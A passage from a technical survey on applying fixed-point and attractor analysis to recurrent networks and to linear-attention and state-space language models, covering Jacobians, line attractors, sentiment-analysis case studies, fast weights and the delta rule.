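# Fixed-point and attractor analysis of linear-attention and state-space language models

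## Background: recurrent states, attention caches and the vocabulary of dynamics

Fixed-point analysis is a method for working out how a trained recurrent neural network does its task. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a fixed-size set of numbers, its recurrent state, from each item to the next. The analyst looks for fixed points, states that the network's update leaves unchanged while the input stays the same, and then studies how nearby states move. This has worked well in small networks, including some trained on language tasks. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues found that networks trained to tell positive reviews from negative ones kept a running tally of sentiment along a line of almost-fixed points (*Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, 2019).

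The method could not be applied to transformers, because a transformer keeps a record of every earlier piece of text. The record grows with the text, so there is no fixed-size state to analyse. Some newer language models, with layers such as linear attention, Mamba or RWKV, have a fixed-size state again. What the method can do with these models depends on what kind of state they have and what input they receive, and describing both requires some vocabulary.

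### Tokens, layers and the recurrent update

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), passes the vector through a stack of layers, and converts the result into a probability for every token that could come next. Each layer has its own learned weights.

A recurrent layer computes its new state from its old state and the current input:

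h_t = F(h_(t-1), x_t)

Here t counts tokens, x_t is the input at token t, and h_t is the state after that token. The function F has the same weights at every token, and h_t contains as many numbers as h_(t-1). Fixed-point analysis relies on both facts. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026) defines a state as the variables that, together with the current input, determine the future without the full past. If a recurrent network with a state of 1,000 numbers has just processed a novel, any information from the novel that affects its later outputs must therefore be in those 1,000 numbers.

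Transformers and most of the newer recurrent language models also have a residual stream, a vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. If r enters layer l, then r + f_l(r) leaves it. The stream runs from layer to layer within a single token position. Each token's stream starts from that token's embedding, and earlier text can affect it only through layers that use earlier positions or carry a state.

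### Softmax attention and its growing cache

In a transformer, the layers that look back use softmax attention. From the residual stream at token t such a layer computes a query q_t, a key k_t and a value v_t, all of them vectors. It compares the query with the key of every token so far and returns a weighted average of the values:

o_t = sum over i ≤ t of w_(t,i) v_i

w_(t,i) = exp(q_t · k_i / √d) / (sum over j ≤ t of exp(q_t · k_j / √d))

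where d is the length of a key. The exponential makes every weight positive and the division makes the weights add up to one. If one key matches the query much better than the rest, its token takes nearly all the weight, however far back it stands.

The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text goes on, so in practice programs store them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. The cache gains one key and one value per token in every attention layer. *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (Oren, Hassid and colleagues, 2024) puts the cache for LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from 2023, at 0.28 gigabytes for 512 tokens and 2.18 gigabytes for 4,096.

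### Why fixed-point analysis has no direct object in a softmax transformer

A fixed point is a state h that satisfies h = F(h, x) for some constant input x. This equation makes sense only if F returns the same kind of object that it receives. The attention cache update takes t keys and t values and returns t + 1 of each, so no cache can equal its own successor, even if the text repeats one word forever. The update also leaves old entries unchanged, so nothing in the cache decays or settles, and the concept of attraction does not apply.

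The residual stream keeps the same size from layer to layer, but each layer has different weights, so passing through the layers does not repeat a single function. The stack also ends after a finite number of layers. Al Mubasher and Awad point out that the residual update r + f(r) has the form of one small time step of a differential equation, but they still class a network with residual connections as a finite, static map.

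A transformer still has a state. Oren and colleagues describe it as a recurrent network with an unbounded number of states, one per token. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) writes text generation as (h_t, o_t) = f(h_(t-1), x_t), which is exactly the recurrent form, with the whole cache as h_t. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) treats the accumulated keys and values as an exact internal state. These descriptions fit the definition above, since the cache and the present token determine what follows. But the transformer lacks a state of constant size that the same function maps back into its own space at each token.

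Oren and colleagues held the attention cache to a constant size by capping it at k entries and, at each step after it filled, dropping the entry with the lowest attention weight. On a test of book-length texts, three families of models with about 7 billion parameters came within 0.4 points of their normal perplexity (a measure of prediction error) with an eighth of the full cache. Answering questions about research papers needed half of the full cache. These models therefore often behaved as though their memory were bounded.

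A bounded cache has fixed points, but they may be of little use. In the simplest case, a single layer keeps only the last k tokens and does not encode their positions. Under constant input, its cache fills with k copies of one key and one value and then stops changing. The layer reaches this fixed point in k steps from any starting state, regardless of its learned weights. Fixed points become informative when the update blends old content with new. This happens in the linear recurrent layers that *Key-Value Means* (2026) contrasts with the transformer's growing cache, because they update one fixed-size state at every token.

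### A network with one number

Most of the vocabulary of dynamics fits into a recurrent network whose state is a single number:

h_t = a h_(t-1) + b

The coefficient a sets how much of the old state survives each step, and b is a constant input. Let a = 0.9 and b = 1. From zero the state goes to 1, then 1.9, then 2.71, and creeps up toward 10. Setting h = ah + b gives the fixed point, b/(1 − a) = 10, and subtracting it from both sides of the update gives

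h_t − 10 = 0.9 (h_(t-1) − 10)

so that each step removes a tenth of the remaining distance, from above or from below. The fixed point is stable: a state pushed slightly away from it comes back. That makes it an attractor, a state (or set of states) to which nearby states return. Its basin of attraction, the set of starting states that end up there, is in this case the whole number line.

The time constant measures how long the return takes. Maheswaranathan and colleagues derive it by writing the shrinking factor a^t as e^(−t/τ), which gives τ = |1 / ln|a||, in tokens. For a = 0.9, it is about 9.5 tokens, the time in which the distance falls to 37 per cent of its starting value. The time constant grows rapidly as a approaches one, reaching about 100 tokens at a = 0.99 and about 1,000 at a = 0.999, so a change in the third decimal place can extend a memory from a paragraph to several pages.

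Other values of a produce different behaviour, here with b = 1 throughout:

| a | Fixed point | Path from zero | Time constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10, stable | 1, 1.9, 2.71, … toward 10 | 9.5 steps (decay) |
| 1 | none | 1, 2, 3, … | infinite |
| 1.1 | −10, unstable | 1, 2.1, 3.31, … without limit | 10.5 steps (growth) |
| −1 | 0.5, neutral | 1, 0, 1, 0, … | infinite |

With a = 1, the network counts steps. If b is zero instead, every state is a fixed point and the network keeps its starting value. With a = 1.1, a fixed point exists, but the state converges to it only if it starts there. A state that starts at −9.9, only 0.1 away, is almost 12 away after 50 steps. With a = −1, the state alternates between two values and so records whether the number of steps so far is odd or even, which no positive a can do.

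### Many dimensions: Jacobians and eigenvalues

Real states contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, and F is often nonlinear. The Jacobian J then takes over the role of a. It is the matrix of derivatives of the updated state with respect to the old state, and close to a fixed point h_fix, with the input constant,

h_t − h_fix ≈ J (h_(t-1) − h_fix)

An eigenvector of J is a direction that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix scales it. Along each eigenvector, the network behaves like the one-number example with a equal to the eigenvalue. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and describe a rotation that grows if their magnitude is above one and decays if it is below one. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo, 2026) states the resulting rule that a fixed point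 is stable if all eigenvalues have magnitude below one and unstable if at least one has magnitude above one. A saddle point has some eigenvalues of each kind. Saddles often lie on the border between two basins, where a small push determines which attractor the state ends in.

The Hartman–Grobman theorem guarantees that a nonlinear network behaves qualitatively like its linearization near a fixed point, if no eigenvalue of the linearization has magnitude exactly one. This condition is awkward for networks with long memory, which need eigenvalues very close to one. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, acknowledge this theoretical gap but say that it has not seemed to cause major trouble in practice. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, had already applied linearization to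 "slow points" as well as true fixed points. At a slow point the state still moves, but so little that the linear part of the update outweighs the rest.

### Continuous attractors and slow manifolds

Consider a state made of two numbers, h and g, with h_t = h_(t-1) and g_t = 0.5 g_(t-1). The value of h never changes, while g halves at every step and is soon close to zero. Every point with g = 0 is a fixed point, and these points form a line. The line attracts states that start off it but is neutral along its length, so a state shifted along the line stays at its new position. This is a line attractor, the one-dimensional case of a continuous attractor. It can store a graded quantity, such as a running total, indefinitely.

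The line of fixed points is also fragile. If the coefficient of h changes from 1 to 0.999, every fixed point on the line disappears except the one at zero. Over 100 steps, though, the behavior barely changes, because g still drops to zero at once and h loses less than a tenth of its value. The line has become a slow manifold, a low-dimensional surface along which the state moves much more slowly than it moves toward the surface.

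Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024) show in *Back to the Continuous Attractor* that this is the general pattern in smooth continuous-time systems. If a continuous attractor is bounded and attracts nearby states strongly enough, a sufficiently small change to the equations leaves a surface of the same shape close to the old one, with slow drift along it. They also perturbed a six-neuron model of the ring on which a fruit fly represents its heading. The ring of fixed points broke up into 2 to 12 isolated points, but the ring itself remained as an attracting surface. A true line attractor is therefore an idealisation in a trained network. Researchers can instead measure the speed of the drift, and whether it matters depends on the length of the text.

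### Lyapunov exponents

Eigenvalues at a fixed point describe the dynamics only near that point. When the state keeps moving, the analyst has to track a small difference between two states, multiplying it by the Jacobian of each step. A Lyapunov exponent is the long-run average exponential rate at which such a difference grows or shrinks. A state with N numbers has N Lyapunov exponents. Clark (2026) explains in *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks* that a tiny ball of starting states deforms into an ellipsoid, and that each exponent is the rate at which one of the ellipsoid's axes lengthens or shortens.

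In the one-number network, the exponent is ln|a|, which is −0.105 for a = 0.9, zero for a = 1 and a = −1, and 0.095 for a = 1.1. The exponent is more useful when a changes from step to step. Suppose a alternates between 0.5 and 1.5. Every two steps multiply a difference by 0.75, so the exponent is −0.14 and differences die out, even though the average of a is one and half of the steps enlarge them.

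The sign of the largest Lyapunov exponent is the usual summary of a network's dynamics. If it is negative, small differences between states vanish, and the starting state stops affecting the current one. If it is positive and the state stays within bounds, the network is chaotic. Near zero, at what *Slow Transition to Low-Dimensional Chaos in Heavy-Tailed Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) calls the edge of chaos, differences neither grow nor fade quickly, and long memory is possible.

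### Constant input, changing input and a model fed its own output

A recurrent network has fixed points in the strict sense only when its input is held constant, and each fixed point belongs to a particular input. Sussillo and Barak trained a network to produce sine waves at 51 frequencies, with a constant input to select the frequency. They found one fixed point for each input value, and it did not exist under the others. Text has no obvious constant input. Maheswaranathan and colleagues used a vector of zeros and got the same results with the average word vector, which was very close to zero. One could also repeat a single token indefinitely. A network rarely or never receives such inputs when processing ordinary text, so a fixed point found with them still needs to be checked against real text.

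**Changing input.** When a model reads text, each token selects a different map, and a fixed point of one map is usually not a fixed point of the next. If a = 0.9 again and b alternates between 1 and 0, the state settles into alternating between 5.26 and 4.74 from any start, so the attractor is a path determined by the input. *The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks* (Ceni, Ashwin and colleagues, 2020) treats this as one case among several. A network has the "echo state property" if a given input sequence leads it to a single path whatever its initial state. Other networks have several stable paths for the same input, and the initial state determines which one the network follows. The number of stable paths can change with the input while the weights stay the same. A network with several stable paths can remember a context, since the same words change its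 state differently depending on what came before.

Lyapunov exponents can still be used when the input changes over time. In *On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs*, Vogt, Shlizerman and colleagues (2020) rely on a theory in which all input sequences from one stationary source (one whose statistics do not drift) have the same stability properties. They expect the theory to cover written language, though the analytical results typically assume uncorrelated random inputs. Their estimates for a network trained on *War and Peace* were averaged over ten sequences of 100 characters, which is long enough for the estimates to level off but short for judging memory over thousands of steps.

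When a language model writes, a program picks a token from the predicted probabilities and feeds it back as the next input. This loop can change the model's stability. For example, the one-number network with a = 0.9 is stable on its own, but if it receives 0.2 times its own state as input, its effective coefficient becomes 1.1 and its state grows without bound. Ceni and colleagues account for this feedback in many dimensions by adding a feedback term to the recurrent weights before they compute the Jacobian.

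Tokens complicate the correction because they are discrete. A small change in the state has no effect through the loop unless it changes the chosen token, in which case the next input is a different vector. If the program always takes the most probable token, the state and the last token determine everything that follows, so fixed points and cycles become possible again without outside input. Text that repeats the same phrase may be a sign of such a cycle, although the state can keep drifting while the words repeat. If the program samples tokens at random, two runs from the same state will generally diverge, even in a network that forgets small differences.

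## How fixed-point analysis explained earlier recurrent networks

The standard method for fixed-point analysis comes from Sussillo and Barak. They trained recurrent networks, including one with 1,000 units, by specifying the desired outputs but not how the networks should produce them.

### The search for fixed and slow points

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a constant input x. If the task consists of brief pulses with silence in between, x is zero. If the network receives a steady instruction, x is the value of that instruction.
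2. Run the network on its task, record the states it visits, and draw a sample of them as starting points.
3. From each starting point, adjust h to minimise q(h) = ½ ||F(h, x) − h||², which is half the squared distance that the state would move in one step. The weights do not change.
4. Merge duplicates. States where q is zero are fixed points, and states where q is small but positive are slow points.
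5. At each point, compute the Jacobian J with its eigenvalues and eigenvectors.

Running the network until it settles is simpler but finds only attractors. Running it backwards finds points that repel in every direction. Neither method finds saddles, because they attract along some directions and repel along others.

The minimisation can also end at a state that is not a fixed point. The gradient of q is (J − I)^T (F(h, x) − h), where I is the identity matrix. Away from a fixed point, this gradient can be zero only if J has an eigenvalue of exactly one. For example, the network h_t = h_(t-1) + h_(t-1)² + 0.01, whose state is a single number, has no fixed point. Its state moves least at h = 0, by 0.01, and its Jacobian there is one.

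Sussillo and Barak's clearest case is a network that remembers three bits. It receives brief pulses of +1 or −1 on three input channels, and each of its three outputs must hold the sign of the last pulse on its own channel. The search found 26 fixed points from 600 starting states. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of three bits. Two had four unstable directions and no obvious use. The other 16 were saddles with a single unstable direction, and trajectories that started just off them ran to the attractors on either side. The researchers tested whether the network used the saddles by taking one transition between memories and gradually raising the pulse from zero to full size. As the pulse grew, the state passed closer to a saddle and then switched to the other memory, so the saddle marks the threshold between the two.

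In the network that generated sine waves, each of the 51 fixed points had exactly two unstable directions, and the rotation rate computed from their eigenvalues closely matched the frequency that the network produced. Linearization was useful here even though the state circled far from any fixed point, where the linear approximation could easily have failed.

*Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) still uses this search, on networks that switch between two rhythms, and accepts a point if the squared step is below 10^(−10). *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marraffa, Krause and colleagues, 2025) criticises the cutoffs for slow points as subjective. But there is a good reason to accept approximate points. A true fixed point holds a state forever, while training covers only a finite time, as *Implementing Inductive bias for different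 navigation tasks through diverse RNN attractors* (2020) points out. In that study's navigation networks, states left to relax for too long reached fixed points irrelevant to the task.

### What linearization guarantees

Where the Hartman–Grobman theorem applies, a continuous change of coordinates turns the nonlinear network's trajectories near a fixed point into those of the linearization. The eigenvalues of J alone therefore determine whether the point is an attractor, a saddle or a repeller, and how many directions lead away from it.

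The theorem's guarantee holds only within some region around the fixed point, and the theorem does not specify the region's size. Marraffa and colleagues note that this region cannot contain a second isolated fixed point or a cycle. The Jacobian at a saddle therefore cannot reveal which attractors lie on either side, so Sussillo and Barak had to simulate the full network to identify them.

The theorem does not apply when an eigenvalue of the Jacobian has magnitude one. For example, the networks h_t = h_(t-1) − h_(t-1)³ and h_t = h_(t-1) + h_(t-1)³ both have a Jacobian of one at zero, but small states shrink toward zero in the first and grow away from it in the second. The difference comes from the cubic term, which linearization discards. The theorem also does not apply to line attractors, because the Jacobian at every point on one has an eigenvalue of magnitude one.

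Slow points also fall outside the theorem. Sussillo and Barak justified linearizing there with two inequalities, which require the linear effect of a displacement to exceed both the leftover drift and the second-order term. The linear part therefore dominates only in a shell around the slow point, where displacements are large enough to outweigh the drift but small enough to limit the effect of curvature. Marraffa and colleagues, however, hold that linear approximations are not valid around slow points. The inequalities support a short-term numerical approximation but don't guarantee where trajectories end up. The accuracy of the approximation has to be measured on the states that a network visits.

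### Sentiment as a position on a line

Maheswaranathan and colleagues made that measurement in a study of sentiment classification that became the standard application of fixed-point analysis to language. They trained four kinds of recurrent network to label text as positive or negative. One was a plain ("vanilla") network, and the other three, the LSTM, the GRU and the update gate RNN, were gated, meaning that learned factors control how much of the state each step overwrites. They trained each kind on three datasets: 500,000 Yelp reviews, 50,000 film reviews from IMDB, and 11,855 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. A fixed set of readout weights converted the final state into a prediction.

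After training, two or three directions accounted for about 90 per cent of the variance in the states. The search found about 500 approximate fixed points per architecture, which lay along a curve parallel to the readout weights. It accepted only points where the mean squared change per unit was below 10^(−8), so a typical unit moved by less than 0.0001 per step. Over a Yelp review of average length, about 175 words, such a unit would drift by less than 0.02 even if it moved in the same direction at every step. When the researchers cut off the input at a randomly chosen state, the network nearly stopped moving within a few steps.

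Linearization also explains how words move the state along the curve. A word x that arrives k tokens before the end of the review changes the final state by

sum over a of λ_a^k r_a (l_a · J_inp x)

where J_inp is the matrix of derivatives of the updated state with respect to the input. For each eigenvalue λ_a of the recurrent Jacobian, the left eigenvector l_a measures how much of the word's push enters that mode, and the right eigenvector r_a is the direction in which the state then moves. In the slowest mode, the product l_1 · J_inp x was large and of one sign for words like "great", large and of the other sign for words like "horrible", and close to zero for neutral words. The direction r_1 pointed along the line of fixed points. The network therefore added up the sentiment of the words as it read.

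In the LSTM trained on Yelp, the slowest mode had a time constant of about 1,000 tokens and the next two about 100 each. At the end of a 175-word review, the first word keeps about 84 per cent of its effect in the slowest mode but only about 17 per cent in those two.

The linear approximation at the nearest fixed point predicted the next state with an error of around 10 per cent. These errors accumulated over many steps, and the linearized LSTM classified reviews much worse than the original. A linear model trained directly on the task scored only about 3 per cent below the LSTM, so the poor classification came from the approximation rather than from the limits of linear models. Linearization correctly identified the LSTM's mechanism but did not produce a working replacement for the network.

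The task was also an easy case for this explanation, because it required little more than a running tally. A bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order, scored 93.4 per cent on Yelp, against 95.1 for the LSTM and 95.8 for the GRU. On IMDB it beat all four recurrent networks. The vanilla network on Yelp, which scored below the bag-of-words classifier, was an exception to the general pattern and had an unstable oscillation.

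### "Not" and "extremely"

A bag-of-words model, which tallies good and bad words, gets "not bad" wrong. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, found that shuffling the words of each review lowered the gated networks' accuracy by about 4 per cent, close to that of the bag-of-words model. The networks' advantage over that model evidently came from using word order.

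To isolate the effect, the researchers first built a toy language in which one word doubled the value of the next word and another reversed the sign of the next four words. In the trained network, ordinary sentiment words moved the state along the line attractor. The doubling word pushed the state off the line for one step, and the reversing word pushed it off for four. While the state was off the line, the input Jacobian J_inp was different, so the same word had a different effect.

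They then searched for this signature in a GRU trained on Yelp by measuring how much each of the 10,000 most common words changed J_inp. They found "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", along with less obvious words such as "zero" and "poisoning". Two directions, both perpendicular to the line attractor, captured 96.2 per cent of the variance in the modifiers' displacements. The modifiers' effect decayed with average time constants of 2.6 tokens along one direction and 4.3 along the other. "Zero" and "five" acted only along the faster-decaying direction, which fits their use in "zero stars" and "five stars".

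The line attractor was visible in the two directions of greatest variance, but these displacements were not. An analyst who looked only at those directions would have missed how the network handled negation.

When the researchers removed the modifier directions from the network's state at every step, the network could no longer handle context but still added up sentiment. Its learned starting state also lay off the line, in a position that exaggerated the effect of a review's first words. Removing that displacement lowered test accuracy by 0.17 per cent, or 68 reviews, whereas removing a random two-dimensional component did not lower it.

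The explanation was precise enough for Maheswaranathan and Sussillo to use it to improve a bag-of-words model. They added modifiers whose effects decay and gave extra weight to the beginning and end of each document. The improved model reached 95.63 per cent accuracy on Yelp, closing about 90 per cent of the gap between the plain bag-of-words model and the GRU.

### Seven intents and fewer attractors

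With more than two classes, a recurrent network's states can occupy fewer dimensions than expected. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues trained recurrent networks on SNIPS, a set of 14,484 voice-assistant requests with seven intents, such as playing music or rating a book. Based on earlier work on text classification, they expected the states to fill N − 1 dimensions for N classes, or six for SNIPS. With 20 hidden units, GRU and vanilla networks needed only four dimensions to account for 95 per cent of the variance in their states, and LSTMs needed five.

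The final states formed seven well-separated clusters, and each cluster lined up with the readout weights for its intent. The fixed points did not match them one to one. Starting from more than 25,000 visited states, with the input set to zero, the search found the following:

| Network | Hidden units | Attractors | Saddles, one unstable direction | Saddles, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 10 | 5 | 9 | 7 |
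| Vanilla | 16 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| GRU | 10 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| GRU | 16 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

With only three attractors, the network cannot store each of the seven answers in its own attractor. Requests are short, and the readout uses the state at the last word, before the network has had time to settle. The answer therefore depends on where the state is at that moment, though the fixed points may still shape its path. The three-bit memory network, by contrast, has to hold its answer through long gaps between inputs.

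The geometry of the hidden states helped diagnose errors that ordinary accuracy scores do not distinguish. On ATIS, a set of airline queries in which almost 74 per cent of examples share one intent, a GRU scored 93.7 per cent overall but failed on several rare intents. The states for flight-number requests formed a distinct cluster, but the readout weights were not aligned with it. The states for meal questions, which had six training examples, formed no coherent cluster.

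### The fragility of continuous attractors

Since almost any change to the weights destroys a line attractor, training should practically never produce one: it adjusts the weights constantly and stops at an arbitrary point. Ságodi and colleagues illustrate the objection with two units that inhibit each other. With w for the strength of the inhibition, the equations are

dx_1/dt = −x_1 + max(0, 1 − w x_2)

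dx_2/dt = −x_2 + max(0, 1 − w x_1)

If w = 1, every non-negative pair with x_1 + x_2 = 1 is a fixed point. In continuous time, the eigenvalue of 0 along this line means that a small displacement neither grows nor decays, and the eigenvalue of −2 across it means that a displacement decays. At w = 0.99, only the midpoint is still a fixed point, and the difference between the units shrinks toward zero at a rate of 0.01. At w = 1.01, the midpoint is unstable and the state drifts to one of the two ends. The three values of w therefore give three different systems under the usual classification.

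Their behavior over short times is nearly the same, however. In all three, the state quickly falls onto the line or very close to it. At w = 1 it then stays where it is, while at 0.99 and 1.01 it drifts along the line at a rate about 200 times slower. The theorem in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, that a slow manifold survives a small change to the equations, requires four conditions:

- The set of fixed points is connected and compact, which means that it is in one piece, finite in extent, and includes its own edges.
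- The set is normally hyperbolic. For an attractor, this means that nearby states approach it at a rate that stays clear of zero everywhere, while motion along the set is neutral.
- The equations are sufficiently smooth. The two-unit example has a kink, and for such systems the set must attract from everywhere, which it does here.
- The change to the equations is sufficiently small.

The surviving surface still attracts nearby states, and states on it stay there, except possibly at its edges. The average error in a stored value after time t is at most t times the highest speed along the surface. For example, a memory that drifts by at most 0.001 per unit of time is off by no more than 0.1 on average after 100 units.

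Ságodi and colleagues tested this on vanilla, LSTM and GRU networks with 64 to 256 units, trained to store an angle or track a changing one. All the solutions contained a slow ring, usually with stable points and saddles alternating along it. Over the 256 time steps used in training, the error stayed within the predicted bound. Some networks that performed equally well over that span had very different errors later, after each network's state had drifted to one of its own stable points. Finding a slow manifold therefore supports claims about memory only up to a certain input length.

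Later papers agree on the facts but describe them differently. Gu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory*, also found alternating stable points and saddles in GRUs and LSTMs that tracked an angle, but they describe the ring as shattered. Their network, which divides each unit's drive by a measure of overall activity, drifted more slowly. Marraffa and colleagues re-examined a published "ring attractor" and found one stable point and one saddle-like point, joined by two paths that form a loop. Such a network would lose the angle entirely if left alone for long enough.

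### Switching between linear systems

A single linearization describes one neighborhood. To follow a network across its whole state space, an analyst can switch from one linear system to another as the state moves, but the search for fixed points does not determine which one to use at a given state. Smith and colleagues solved this by training a second model, the Jacobian switching linear dynamical system, alongside the nonlinear network. With a_t for its state, its update is

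a_t = e_t + J(e_t) (a_(t-1) − e_t) + J_inp(e_t) (x_t − x_fix)

e_t = E(a_(t-1))

E is a small network that takes the current state and returns a nearby point e_t to linearize around. The constant input is x_fix. Both Jacobians come from the nonlinear network, so the two models share those weights. Training penalizes task errors by both the nonlinear network and the switching model, movement of the nonlinear network's state at e_t, and differences between the two models' states.

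On the three-bit memory, the switching model had much less error over whole trials than ordinary linearization had over a single step. On recordings of 202 neurons from a monkey making reaching movements, the model's eigenvalues and eigenvectors were the same at every time step of every trial, so one linear system was enough.

However, joint training can alter the network under study. On the three-bit task, it produced a different arrangement of fixed points from an ordinary GRU's, even when it started from that GRU's trained weights. In such cases, analyzing the jointly trained network does not explain the original. The researchers saw no dramatic change on the reaching data or on a task that required integrating one of two noisy signals.

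Selective state-space layers, such as those in Mamba, have a switching linear form by construction. Their update is S_t = A_t S_(t-1) + (write at t), where S_t is the layer's recurrent state and the write is the term added to it. The current input sets both the transition matrix A_t and the write. Given the layer's inputs, each step is exactly linear in the state, so no linearization error accumulates. The input determines which linear system applies at each step, unlike in Smith and colleagues' model, where the state determines it.

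### What the method assumed

The successes above depended on five properties of the networks and tasks:

- **A fixed-size state.** The search compares a state with its successor, so both must contain the same numbers of the same kind.
- **The same map at every step.** Researchers obtained this by holding the input at zero or at a steady instruction. For sentiment it was a reasonable stand-in for real text, because neutral words hardly moved the state.
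- **A nonlinear update.** If F(h, x) = Ah + b, the fixed points solve (I − A)h = b, which needs no search and never has several isolated solutions. Eight separate memories are then impossible under one constant input. So is the mechanism for "not", in which the effect of a word depends on the current state.
- **Low-dimensional dynamics.** A few hundred points can trace out a line or a ring. They would reveal little about a surface with 50 dimensions.
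- **A known variable to track.** The researchers knew in advance that the network had to store three bits, an angle or a sentiment score, and could check each direction in the state against it. A model trained to predict the next token of arbitrary text has no single variable of this kind.

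## How linear attention and state-space models become recurrent networks

Changing one function in softmax attention gives it a fixed-size state. State-space models are derived from a differential equation but have almost the same update.

### From softmax attention to a running sum

Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, began by writing attention with a general similarity function, sim:

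o_t = (sum over i ≤ t of sim(q_t, k_i) v_i) / (sum over i ≤ t of sim(q_t, k_i))

Softmax attention is the case sim(q, k) = exp(q · k / √d). Any function that is never negative would also do, and the researchers picked one that splits into a query part and a key part:

sim(q, k) = φ(q) · φ(k)

Here φ, the feature map, is a fixed function that turns a vector into another vector of finite length. The numerator is now a sum of terms (φ(q_t) · φ(k_i)) v_i. Since φ(q_t) is the same in all of them, it can move outside the sum:

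numerator = (sum over i ≤ t of φ(k_i) v_i^T)^T φ(q_t)

The product φ(k_i) v_i^T is an outer product, a matrix that contains every entry of φ(k_i) multiplied by every entry of v_i. The sum of these matrices no longer involves the query, so the layer can keep it as a running total. The denominator works the same way:

S_t = S_(t-1) + φ(k_t) v_t^T

z_t = z_(t-1) + φ(k_t)

o_t = S_t^T φ(q_t) / (z_t · φ(q_t))

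S_t and the normaliser z_t both start at zero. Their dimensions stay the same however long the text becomes, and the same function updates them at every token, so the layer is a recurrent network.

Replacing the exponential with φ changes the model, because only a feature map with infinitely many entries reproduces the exponential exactly. The rest of the derivation is exact. Katharopoulos and colleagues used φ(x) = elu(x) + 1, which is x + 1 for positive x and e^x for negative x, so every similarity is positive. A squared dot product, (q · k)², also splits exactly into a product of query features and key features, but it needs one feature for every pair of key entries. A key of 64 numbers would become 4,096 features, and the method would save computation only on texts longer than about 4,096 tokens. With the elu map, the models performed about as well as ordinary transformers at generating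 images and recognising speech, and they generated very long sequences up to 4,000 times faster.

Training does not have to go token by token. When the whole text is available, a program can compute all the outputs together. Leaving out φ and the normaliser, and stacking queries, keys and values as the rows of Q, K and V, the outputs are

O = (Q K^T ⊙ M) V

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and M is a mask that sets the weight of later tokens to zero. In practice, as Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026), in *Gated DeltaNet-2*, explain, programs cut the text into chunks, use matrix products within each chunk and pass only the state from one chunk to the next. All of these methods give the same outputs apart from rounding, so a researcher can compute S_t at any token even if the training code never did.

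Computing in chunks requires the update to be linear in S. Two consecutive steps, A_2 (A_1 S_0 + W_1) + W_2, where W_1 and W_2 are the writes, can then be combined into a single step with transition matrix A_2 A_1 and write A_2 W_1 + W_2. The steps of a GRU or LSTM cannot be combined this way because they apply nonlinear functions to the state. Designers of the newer layers have therefore kept the state update linear to speed up training.

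### Fast weights

The idea is older than transformers. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, traced it to networks that Schmidhuber described in 1991 and 1992. In those networks, a "slow" network with ordinary trained weights produced two vectors, a_t and b_t, at each step. Their outer product changed the weights W of a second, "fast" network:

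W_t = σ(W_(t-1) + a_t b_t^T), y_t = W_t x_t

If the activation function σ is the identity and the input x_t passes through a query projection before being multiplied by W_t, this is linear attention without the normaliser. The state S_t (W_t transposed) is the weight matrix of a small linear network that maps keys to values, and every token updates it. Researchers had built memories from outer products since at least 1961, including Hopfield's 1982 network. Those systems stored given patterns by fixed rules, whereas Schmidhuber's network learned which vectors to associate.

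Schlag and colleagues also questioned the running normaliser. It adds up positive numbers and so grows with every token, which they considered a source of instability. They instead rescaled each key and query so that its entries sum to one, and their language models did not need the running normaliser as well. Layers such as Kimi Delta Attention have no z_t either, and their basic form is

S_t = S_(t-1) + k_t v_t^T, o_t = S_t^T q_t

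where any feature map is already part of k_t and q_t.

### Two overlapping keys

A small example shows what this kind of state can and cannot store. Let the key k_1 = (1, 0) be paired with the value 2, and the key k_2 = (0.6, 0.8) with the value 5. Both keys have length one, and their dot product is 0.6. Since each value is a single number, the state is a column of two numbers.

After k_1 the state is (2, 0). The token with k_2 adds 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which makes the state (5, 4). Querying with k_1 now returns 5 instead of 2, and querying with k_2 returns 6.2 instead of 5. In each case the error is the other key's value multiplied by 0.6. In general, for keys of length one,

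S^T k_j = v_j + (sum over i ≠ j of (k_i · k_j) v_i)

so the memory is accurate only if the stored keys are perpendicular to each other. A space of d_k dimensions has room for at most d_k perpendicular keys. Schlag and colleagues therefore expected purely additive layers to run out of capacity once a text has more tokens than a key has dimensions, which in many models means a few hundred tokens at most.

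A normaliser would not remove the interference. Dividing by the sum of the weights, 1 + 0.6, gives 3.125 for the query k_1, which is still a blend of 2 and 5. If the keys and queries were five times as long, softmax attention would return 2.003, with almost no blending, because the exponential magnifies the difference between the two dot products. In normalised linear attention the extra length cancels, leaving the result at 3.125.

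### The delta rule

Schlag and colleagues reduced the interference by letting the layer look up a key before writing to it. If the state already returns r_t for the key k_t, the layer writes only the difference between the new value and r_t:

r_t = S_(t-1)^T k_t

S_t = S_(t-1) + β_t k_t (v_t − r_t)^T

This is the delta rule, which Widrow and Hoff introduced in 1960. The step size β_t lies between 0 and 1, and the layer computes it from the current token.

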